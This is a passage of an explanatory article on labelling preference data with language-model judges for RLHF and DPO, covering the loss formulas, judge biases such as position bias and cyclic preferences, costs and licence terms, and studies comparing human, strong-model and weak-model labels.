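# Labelling preference data with stronger language models: methods, biases and density-ratio scoring

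## What preference labels are and how they train a model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers train language models on large numbers of these labels so that the models write more answers like the better ones and fewer like the worse ones. People did the labelling at first, so the practice was called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known through ChatGPT. Language models now do much of the labelling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in most of the popular datasets for the simpler forms of this training, a leading model rates the outputs of other models. Researchers call this AI feedback, or RLAIF.

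A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The student is the model that trains on these pairs.

### From a base model to a student

Training starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. A base model continues text rather than answering. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with Jeb Bush, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

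Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. Developers train the base model on example answers, still by next-word prediction. The resulting SFT model can follow a question-and-answer format, but it has learned only by imitation, and the examples don't show which answers to avoid. Good examples are also expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is seldom one correct answer to write out. Preference training relies on the fact that comparing two drafts is much easier than writing the ideal one.

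Liu and colleagues give an example of a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by today's standards, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and it is worth checking the latest sources. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer.

Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018, so accuracy may fully explain the choice. But the chosen answer is also about thirty words longer, more polite and more hedged, and the label doesn't include the reason for the choice. A student trained on thousands of such pairs will learn whatever tends to distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not the annotators cared about it. Both answers in a pair can also be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the label then marks the less wrong one as chosen.

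### The Bradley–Terry model and reward models

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some account of how quality produces them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each answer a hidden score r and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1, so A is preferred with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Because only the difference matters, a single score has no meaning on its own, and scores for different prompts can't be compared.

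Developers use this formula to train a reward model. They usually take a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the copy to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 for a label in favour of A and 1.31 for a label in favour of B. Training on the second label would bring the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

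In classic RLHF, the student next generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the student close to the SFT model. Without it, the student could drift to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random labelling errors but not for consistent bias. An annotator who occasionally picks the worse answer at random does little harm, because with enough labels the errors only narrow the gap between scores somewhat. But if every labeller slightly favours longer answers, the fitted scores will include a bonus for length, and the fitting procedure cannot separate that bonus from quality.

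### The log-probability of an answer

Direct preference optimization is the other main way to use preference pairs. It works with the probabilities that language models assign to whole answers, and it needs no reward model.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

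For simplicity, suppose the better answer about South Africa is shortened to "Cyril Ramaphosa." and consists of three tokens. If the model gives "Cyril" a probability of 0.5, then "Ramaphosa" 0.8 and the full stop 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which is −1.02. If the tokens of "Jacob Zuma." get 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, that answer's log-probability is −1.13, so the model gives the right answer only a slightly higher probability than the wrong one.

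Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the log-probability of any answer, even one the model didn't write, by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so the raw sum is a poor measure of quality because long answers score low almost regardless of how good they are.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a student can learn from the pairs directly, with the same goal as classic RLHF but without a separate reward model and without writing new answers during training. The method, DPO, minimises this loss over all pairs, where A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one:

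loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β · log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, and π(A|x) and π₀(A|x) are the probabilities of answer A under the student and the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the student from before this training, normally the SFT model, so the logarithm of the ratio π(A|x)/π₀(A|x) measures how far the student has moved towards or away from answer A. β is a positive number that the developer sets. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, but β times the log-ratio, called the implicit reward, replaces the score r.

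At the start, the student and reference models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of "Cyril Ramaphosa." has risen by 0.5, to −0.52, and that of "Jacob Zuma." has fallen by 1.5, to −2.63. The gap between the log-ratios is now 2. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid's input is 0.2 and the loss drops to 0.60. With β at 0.5, the same change would lower the loss to 0.31. A high β therefore keeps the student close to the reference, because a small change is enough to make a pair's loss low.

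Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is large when the student's implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and close to zero when they already favour the chosen answer by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the student could degenerate when they left this weighting out. The loss does not include how much better the chosen answer was, so it treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one as the same label.

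The loss depends only on the gap. If "Cyril Ramaphosa." had lost 1 and "Jacob Zuma." had lost 3, the gap would again be 2 and the loss again 0.60, even though the student would be less likely to give the right answer than before training. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice, with both answers losing probability and the rejected one losing more. The lost probability goes to other answers, which the pair gives no information about. It is unclear how much harm this does.

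Lambert reports that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO in most comparisons, but he considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

### Why models replace people as annotators

The most obvious reason to use a model instead of human annotators is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent. At those rates, labelling 100,000 pairs costs at least $100,000 with humans and less than $1,000 with a model. Models are also faster, which matters to a team that wants to try five versions of a dataset and cannot wait for five rounds of human annotation.

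Human annotators also disagree with one another. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that this limits accuracy on several older test sets of human preferences to between 60 and 70%. A model can label far more consistently, which is an improvement where the disagreement comes from carelessness. But some disagreement reflects differences in what people want, and a consistent labeller removes the evidence of those differences.

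Lambert's rule of thumb, which is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are biased but not very noisy. If it is right, model labels are a worse bargain than their lower price suggests, because preference training tolerates noise in the labels but teaches the model their bias. Companies still use human data, and many regard it as a major advantage over competitors.

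Three routes lead to a label without a human annotator:

- Ask a judge, meaning a language model with a prompt that tells it to compare or score the answers.
- Compare two models' probabilities, and mark as chosen the answer that gains more log-probability in going from the weaker model to the stronger one.
- Go by which model wrote the answer: for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size.

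All three usually involve a "stronger" model, which can mean one that is more capable, so it knows more and solves harder problems, or one that is better aligned, so it behaves more as its developers and users want, for instance by answering the question and then stopping. Llama 3.1 405B Base is more capable than many small chat models but worse aligned than nearly all of them. Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B differ mainly in capability. An SFT model and the model that DPO trains from it have the same size and much the same knowledge, and differ mainly in alignment. The two kinds of strength are not fully separate, because better tuning also brings out abilities the base model already had, but a method that works with one kind may fail with the other.

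### Measuring labels and students

A labelling method can succeed in two ways, by marking the right answer and by producing a good student. Researchers measure these separately.

The usual test for preference labels is RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Its core is 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have verified. The method under test scores both answers, and its result is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing gets 50%. Many of the pairs have a checkable reason for the preference, such as when one answer is working code and the other is the same code with a bug. Others test whether a method gives a higher score to refusing a dangerous request, or to a polished answer that addresses the wrong question. Trick questions like these last ones are harder than ordinary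 chat. The best open reward model in the original paper scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on the hard chat set.

High scores on RewardBench have become less informative. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor on which models score about 20 points lower. Most of its questions have one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a more serious problem with the original benchmark. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. This correlation deserves limited weight because the top models span a narrow range. One contributing factor could be that, as *RewardBench 2* reports, a reward model from a different model family than the student can do much worse in training than its benchmark score suggests. RewardBench shows whether a method can tell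 better responses from worse ones in fairly clear cases, but it is a weak guide to how well the resulting student will perform.

The students themselves are often evaluated on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The student and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge gives the probability that the student's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The student's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline would get 50% against itself. Many papers also give a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

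*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. A judge model compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with one from an older GPT-4. The judge first works out its own answer, then rates the two on a five-point scale, and does so twice, with their order swapped the second time. One evaluation costs about $20.

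Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and in AlpacaEval 2 it is the same GPT-4 Turbo that serves as the baseline. Their developers defend this with correlations of about 0.98 between the resulting rankings and those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. These correlations are impressive, but they concern the ranking of many models at once. They offer less assurance about a student model trained on labels from one GPT-4 model and evaluated by another, because any bias the two share will raise the win rate whether or not people prefer the answers.

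## How a judge labels a pair of answers

To get preference labels from a judge, a developer has to collect prompts and answers, write the judge's instructions, extract a verdict from its output and turn that verdict into training data. None of this is hard to set up, but choices at every step affect the labels.

### Prompts and answers

Prompts usually come from public datasets. For *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent gathered 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, including open questions, maths problems, multiple-choice questions and requests a model should refuse. Prompts that the student already handles well are of little use. The Tencent team tried 14,000 harmful prompts on its SFT model and kept only the roughly 1,000 that drew a harmful answer.

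Each prompt needs at least two answers. If both come from the student, the label compares answers the student would give, but they may be so similar that the judge has little basis for choosing between them. Answers from a pool of models differ more, including in style, and if one model wins most of its comparisons, the student will pick up that model's habits as well as its strengths. Li and colleagues combined the two approaches, with nine answers per prompt: one from the student, four from similar models and four from others such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. For the harmful prompts, they had the SFT model rewrite its own harmful answer as a harmless one and used the rewrite as the chosen answer, without a comparison.

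### The judge's instructions

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google used a judge prompt with a fairly typical layout in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). The prompt starts with a description of the task, which may be followed by a few worked examples. The text and the two candidate answers come next, followed by an unfinished line, such as "Preferred Response=", for the judge to complete. The team tested a short description, which roughly asks which answer is better, and a long one that resembles the guidelines human annotators get. They also tested having the judge explain its thinking before choosing, which consistently brought the labels closer to human ones. The longer description and the worked examples helped only on some tasks.

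Asking a judge only for the better answer leaves "better" undefined. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, addressed this with a list of written principles called the constitution. Lambert gives "Is the answer truthful?" and "Is the answer encouraging violence?" as examples of such principles. The method uses the principles twice. In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one principle, revises the answer, and then repeats the criticism and revision with other principles. Developers then fine-tune the model on the final revisions.

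The labelling happens in the second stage. A judge gets a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B) and a randomly drawn principle, and picks the answer that is better by that principle. With early models, the judge's input could end in "The answer is:", and the label was whichever of the tokens A and B had the higher probability. Judges now more often write out their reasoning first. In the 2022 work, AI labels covered only harmlessness, and people still labelled for helpfulness.

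The method is attractive because the labelling standard is a document. A developer who dislikes the labels can change a sentence and run the judge again, which is much easier than retraining a few hundred annotators. But a principle about truthfulness only helps if the judge can tell what is true, and rewording the principle cannot give it that ability.

Since late 2024 developers have also written a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One item is a hard rule that the answer must contain exactly five artefacts, while another is only a principle that it should be clearly organised. Checking a narrow item, such as the number of artefacts, is easier than judging overall quality. The drawback is that every prompt needs a new rubric, which in practice another language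 model writes.

### Reading out a verdict

The simplest label is a hard choice between the two answers. The judge writes "1" or "2", or a sentence such as "The first response is better", and a script records the winner.

A soft label also records roughly how clear the win was. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities that the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token, instead of having it write its choice, and rescaled the two to add up to one. Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.50 for "1" and −1.35 for "2". The probabilities are then 0.61 and 0.26, and the soft label for the first answer is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.26), or 0.70. The calculation ignores the remaining 13%, which went to other tokens. This method needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It is also less informative when the judge writes out its reasoning first. Once the judge has written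 a paragraph that ends in favour of answer 1, the token "1" is likely to get nearly all the probability, however close the decision was. A developer can avoid this problem by running the judge several times and using the share of runs that each answer wins.

UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, contains four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, collected from a pool of models. GPT-4 gave each answer separate ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. To get pairs for DPO, users of the dataset commonly average each answer's four ratings, mark the answer with the highest average as chosen and take one of the others as rejected.

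Averaging discards much of the information in the ratings. An answer rated 5, 3, 4 and 5 has the same mean, 4.25, as one rated 4, 5, 5 and 3, though the first is less truthful and the second less helpful. With the separate ratings, a team that counts truthfulness double can choose the second answer without running the judge again, which a single verdict per pair doesn't allow.

The last option is a written critique, which can identify the line where an answer goes wrong, whereas a preference label covers the whole answer. The critique is usually used as reasoning before a score or, as in Constitutional AI, as input for a revision. It can also be used to train a model without being converted to a score. Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, did this with its Composer 2.5 model. A judge with a list of common bugs reads the work of the model being trained, the student,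 and inserts a hint where it finds a bug. Training then moves the student's behaviour without the hint closer to its behaviour with the hint.

### From verdicts to training data

A hard choice goes straight into the reward-model loss or the DPO loss. A soft label needs a small change. Write d for the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B), and p for the soft label in favour of A. The loss for the pair becomes

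loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With p = 0.55 the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.55, at a gap of only 0.20, and rises if the gap grows further. When the two scores start out equal, the slope of the loss is 0.05 in size for the soft label and 0.5 for the hard one, so a near-tie has a tenth of the initial effect on the model. Developers who store only "chosen" and "rejected" train on close pairs as if the preference were certain, unless they discard those pairs.

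Nine answers to one prompt make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Li and colleagues found that their reward model easily overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together. They instead put all the pairs for each prompt into the same training step, which also meant the model had to process each answer only once.

### Position bias

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. For example, a judge might give answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. Running only one order would give a clear verdict, but the other order would reverse it. The standard remedy is to run both orders and average the probabilities, which gives A a soft label of 0.55.

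On the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), the two results are +0.85 and −0.41. If appearing first adds a fixed bonus, the midpoint, 0.22, is the judge's preference between the answers themselves, and the position bonus is 0.63, nearly three times as large. The averaged label's low confidence is therefore appropriate, because the judge barely distinguishes the two answers.

Running both orders doubles the cost. A cheaper option is to run one order, chosen at random for each pair. Individual labels will then be wrong more often, but the position bonus falls on good and bad answers alike, so it acts as noise rather than as a consistent bias. A fixed order, such as always putting the larger model's answer first, is worth avoiding because it always gives the bonus to the same model.

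Lee and colleagues found position bias in their judges, and the smaller judges had more of it. Those judges were Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023, so the finding is weak evidence of how large the bias is in current models. Averaging over both orders of the answers is an easy precaution in any case, and one the Tencent team also took.

### Cyclic preferences

Even a judge without position bias can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). A reward model fits the three labels best by giving all three answers the same score, so the labels cancel out.

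*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured how often a judge's verdicts form a cycle. Llama 3 70B wrote ten answers to each question, and several judges compared the answers in pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the verdicts contained at least one cycle for 64% of the questions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 38% of those in MATH, a set of competition problems.

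A mostly consistent judge can still produce these figures, because ten answers make 120 groups of three and a cycle in any one of them is enough for the whole question to count. If GPT-4o had chosen at random for each of the 45 pairs, it would have had about a one in ten million chance of avoiding a cycle, yet it avoided them on 62% of the maths questions. Many of the ten answers were probably about equally good, which would make any order among them arbitrary. Still, a team that trains on all 45 pairs will include some contradictory labels, and a hard label doesn't show whether it is one of them.

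Hu and colleagues propose adding up the verdicts of several judges, then deleting the verdicts with the smallest total weight needed to break every cycle. Finding the exact minimum is computationally infeasible for large sets, so they approximate it. They tested the method by picking the best of ten answers from Qwen2-72B on five benchmarks. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, the average score was 53.1, and breaking cycles raised it to 55.0. Using three much smaller judges together gave an average of 54.9 before deletion and 57.0 after.

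Combining weak judges gives a decent gain, but the mathematical guarantee behind it assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If all three judges favour longer answers, their combined ranking will have no cycles but will still favour longer answers. Rating each answer separately, as in UltraFeedback, avoids position bias and also rules out cycles, because numbers always have an order. With only five grades, however, it produces many ties.

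### Agreement with human annotators

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label a sample of the same pairs and counting how often their labels match the judge's. Agreement depends heavily on the task. Li and colleagues drew 500 pairs from each main category and compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels with those of human evaluators, excluding ties from the count. The model reasoned before giving its verdict, and they averaged its results over both orders of the answers.

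| Type of prompt | Judge alone | With a check against the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | not applied |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Maths | 56% | 80% |
| Other (reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries) | 57% | not applied |
| All | 59% | 68% |

The 78% on open questions is good, given how often people disagree about such answers. On multiple-choice questions, which have a right answer that people can look up, the judge did no better than chance. The team attributes this to the judge scoring answers for detail and attractive style without reliably working out which one was correct. The student learns from these labels that being right is unimportant, and after it was trained on them, human evaluators found fewer of its answers satisfactory.

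The right-hand column shows a fix in which the judge gets the correct answer and first checks only whether each response reaches it. A correct response automatically beats a wrong one. If both are correct, the judge compares their reasoning, and if both are wrong, they tie. Agreement on multiple choice rose by 34 points, so the judge had mostly struggled to solve the problems but could compare an answer with a solution well enough.

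These numbers are out of date. Lambert counts GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that were too unreliable to supervise a data pipeline, and says GPT-4 and its peers were the first able to judge. Current models solve problems of this kind easily, so the gap between maths and open questions has presumably narrowed. Lambert also thinks training a special judge is usually unnecessary, because the leading laboratories already train their models extensively to judge. He reports that the best results on broader sets of tasks come from sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

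Open questions may now be more worrying than those with known answers, because the judge can't be given an answer key. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Too Good to Be Real*. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and Quora's Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. Then they asked DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama models to write answers aimed at each level. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. The answers that users had voted up had more emotional appeal and memorable phrasing than the others, and slightly less explicit reasoning. A predictor of popularity fitted to the models' answers failed on the real ones, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10.

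The models in this study were writing on request, which is a different task from judging. Reddit votes reward jokes as well as good advice, so a judge may well be right to mark down a witty answer. But if the same preference for visible structure affects a model's judgements, its labels will favour thorough, orderly answers over the ones people enjoy, and swapping the order of the answers will not remove that bias.

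### Reward model or live judge

In the standard form of AI feedback, the judge labels pairs of answers before reinforcement learning starts, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores the student's new answers. Lee and colleagues point out that this is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the judge's verdicts. The method is fast, but the reward model learned from answers the student wrote at the beginning, so its scores become less reliable as the student's answers change, a problem the team calls staleness. Training a new reward model from time to time helps, but requires repeating the whole labelling process.

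The alternative is to query the judge during training. Lee and colleagues had it rate each new answer from 1 to 10, and again used token probabilities instead of the written number. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, that is about 0.36, which is used directly as the reward. The scoring doesn't become outdated as the student changes, because the judge was never trained on the student's early answers. In their test on summaries, with the same small model as judge in both setups, people preferred the student trained with the live judge 60% of the time.

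The live judge must score every answer the student writes, which can take far more calls than labelling a fixed dataset, and each call is slower than one to a small reward model. Lee and colleagues used their smallest judge for this experiment to save computation. Prices have fallen since, and reinforcement learning with rubrics, which puts a judge in the training loop, is now an established method for skills such as scientific reasoning. DPO needs neither a live judge nor a reward model because it trains on the labels directly, though its pairs also go out of date as the student's answers change.

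### Cost and licence terms

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair of nine answers in both orders takes 72 calls to the judge, while rating each answer alone takes nine. Li and colleagues paid ¥0.32 per prompt for the comparisons, or ¥0.35 with the check against correct answers. They estimate that human annotation of the same prompt would cost about ¥150, but their figures of ¥6.3 per pair and 36 pairs come to ¥227. At either price, the judge is several hundred times cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimate more cautiously that it is over ten times cheaper.

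For a company, the licence may matter more than the price. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI assigns the customer ownership of a model's output, including a judge's verdicts, but forbids the customer to use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. The two exceptions are that customers may fine-tune models through OpenAI's own services, and may build models that mainly classify or organise data if they don't distribute or sell them. Carahsoft, an OpenAI reseller, supplies US government customers with a copy of the agreement that contains the same exceptions, along with an addendum from April 2026.

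A reward model kept in-house looks a lot like a classifier, so training one on GPT labels may well be allowed. Using that reward model to train a chatbot for sale is harder to defend, because the labels then indirectly help develop a competing model. The agreement has no clause on reward models or preference labels that would settle the matter. Anthropic's commercial terms, which took effect in June 2025 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, forbid customers from accessing its services to train competing models. Because that wording restricts access by purpose, it covers grading answers as clearly as copying them.

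A Reuters review found Chinese developers training smaller systems on the output of American models, according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), though how common this is remains uncertain. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It alleges that DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade against rubrics, so that Claude worked as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

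The accusation rests on Anthropic's own analysis of internet addresses, account data and payment patterns. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1% of the total, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were for grading. Even part of that would be enough to label a useful dataset. Grading would also be hard to spot, because a single request to grade an answer against a rubric looks the same whether it comes from a rival or from a customer testing its own product. Anthropic relies on volume and repetition across accounts to tell them apart.

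## What training on a stronger model's labels gains

Cheap labels are only worth having if they improve the student model, and the size of the gain depends on the alternative. A developer with access to a strong model could instead pay people for labels, train the student to copy the strong model's own answers, or have a much smaller model label the data. Researchers have tested all three alternatives, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024.

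### Model labels and human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human labels with a larger model's labels on the same pairs. Their student was PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, and their judge was the much larger PaLM 2 L. They used three human-labelled datasets, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the judge's labels, then used each reward model to train a student. Human raters compared the students' answers with the SFT model's. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length.

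| Labels used | Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | Replies rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) | 76% (78%) |
| Judge's | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) | 88% (91%) |
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 64% |

The two students did about equally well, with raters splitting 50–50 on summaries and 52–48 on helpfulness in direct comparisons. Both students wrote summaries over a fifth longer than the SFT model's, and more than half of their lead over that model disappears at equal length. This length effect concerns preference training in general and applies equally to both kinds of label.

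Training on the judge's labels gave clearly better results on harmlessness. But the raters assessed each reply on its own and only for harm, so a student that refused every request would have scored 100%.

Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human labels more accurately than those trained on the judge's labels. Their accuracy was 79% versus 74% for summaries and 76% versus 68% for helpful dialogue. The students still performed equally well, so some of the additional information in human labels apparently doesn't help a student.

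Lee and colleagues then used PaLM 2 XS, a model no larger than the student, to label summaries. It judged poorly, agreeing with people on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. On 56% of pairs, it chose the same position even when the two summaries were swapped. The student trained on its labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time. At equal length, the student's win rate was 59%, the same as for the one trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. Soft labels probably helped, because averaging over both orders turned the small model's least reliable judgements into weak preferences.

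For helpful dialogue, the team also used the student's own starting checkpoint to judge replies during training. Raters preferred the trained student to that checkpoint 66% of the time. No stronger model was involved, so the gain must come from the model being better at recognizing good replies than at writing them consistently.

Differences of a few points in these results mean little, because what appears to be the same recipe for summaries beat the SFT model 71% of the time in one round of rating and 67% in another. One result does suggest that the labels' agreement with people matters. A simpler judge prompt lowered agreement from 78.0% to 76.1%, and the student trained on its labels lost to the main student in 59% of direct comparisons. Such a large effect from a two-point drop is odd, since a fifteen-point difference hardly mattered. Each prompt had only one training run, so chance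 variation in training could explain it.

### Labels and imitation

A model that can label answers can also write answers for a student model to copy. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a student gains anything from GPT-4's labels that it would not gain from copying GPT-4's answers.

The comparison used a fixed set of about 46,000 single questions or requests from ShareGPT, a dataset whose answers come from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also answered the same prompts. Some students were trained only by SFT on answers to all the prompts. Others had SFT on 10% of the prompts, followed by DPO on the remaining 90% with GPT-4's labels. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher, the model being copied, and one from the student. Using fewer prompts for SFT was not much of a handicap, because a Llama 7B model with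 SFT on all the prompts did only slightly better than one with SFT on 10% of them.

When GPT-3.5 supplied the answers for SFT, adding GPT-4's preference labels could raise the win rate by more than ten points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat that result for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing to SFT.

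Sharma and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from using a stronger model to label preferences (the critic) than to write the example answers (the teacher). Popular recipes of the time took answers from GPT-3.5 and labels from GPT-4. The student therefore first learned from GPT-4 through its labels, and researchers credited preference training with an improvement that better example answers would also have given.

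This is less surprising given how little information the labels carry. A hard label is one bit, so DPO on 90% of 46,000 prompts gives the student at most about 41,000 bits (five kilobytes) from GPT-4, while SFT gives it 46,000 complete answers.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate another reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions in place of answers. The teacher's actions cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gives a better average result than learning from half a million pairs of the student's own actions, even though the true quality scores determine the labels. This is because the pairs contain hardly any excellent actions to reinforce. If the student sometimes produced actions better than the teacher's, training on labels could make it better than the teacher, which imitation can't be relied on to do.

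The experiment's main weakness is that GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, with the same prompt template for both roles. Sharma and colleagues chose this deliberately because it should favour students trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and imitation still did well. But the arrangement can also favour imitation. If GPT-4 rates text like its own more highly, a student that copies GPT-4 has an advantage whether or not its answers are better. The team repeated the test with Claude, but the problem remained because Claude was teacher, critic and evaluator. No people compared the answers, and the win rates were not corrected for length.

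The finding also doesn't apply to human labels. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who write example answers in bulk don't write especially good ones but can still recognise a detailed, well-informed answer. A person's labels can therefore teach a student more than the same person's examples. GPT-4, by contrast, writes good answers as easily as it picks them. Labelling may even cost more than writing, since the judge has to read two answers.

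A later study, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), suggests that labels and imitation work best together. A student model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a stronger model wrote one more. A judge rated them all, and the student trained with DPO on pairs whose ratings were far enough apart. Three rounds of this, with GPT-4o as both the stronger model and the judge, raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%.

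Leaving out the stronger model's answers lowered the final win rate by 6 to 10 points, which fits Sharma and colleagues' argument that those answers matter. Keeping only the pairs that the stronger model's answer had won did the same. The judge therefore helped by identifying cases where the student had written the better answer, which imitation and labelling by model size both miss. Tsai and colleagues did not run SFT on the same GPT-4o answers for comparison, so we don't know how far their method beats plain imitation.

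### Large and small annotators

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, examined how good the labelling model has to be by comparing annotators ranging from OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, to GPT-4. They used about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and hid the human labels on half of them.

Tao and Li first trained the three smaller annotators on the other half, using SFT on the answers people had chosen and then DPO on the human labels. To label a new pair, they computed the annotator's implicit reward for each answer, which measures how much more probable the answer became during DPO, and marked the answer with the higher reward as chosen. They gave GPT-4 no such training, only a prompt based on Lee and colleagues' work. The student was always OPT-1.3B, and a separate reward model scored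 its answers. Before any training, the student scored about 2.2.

| Annotator | Training for the task | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | prompt only | 4.52 |
| People | – | 4.63 |

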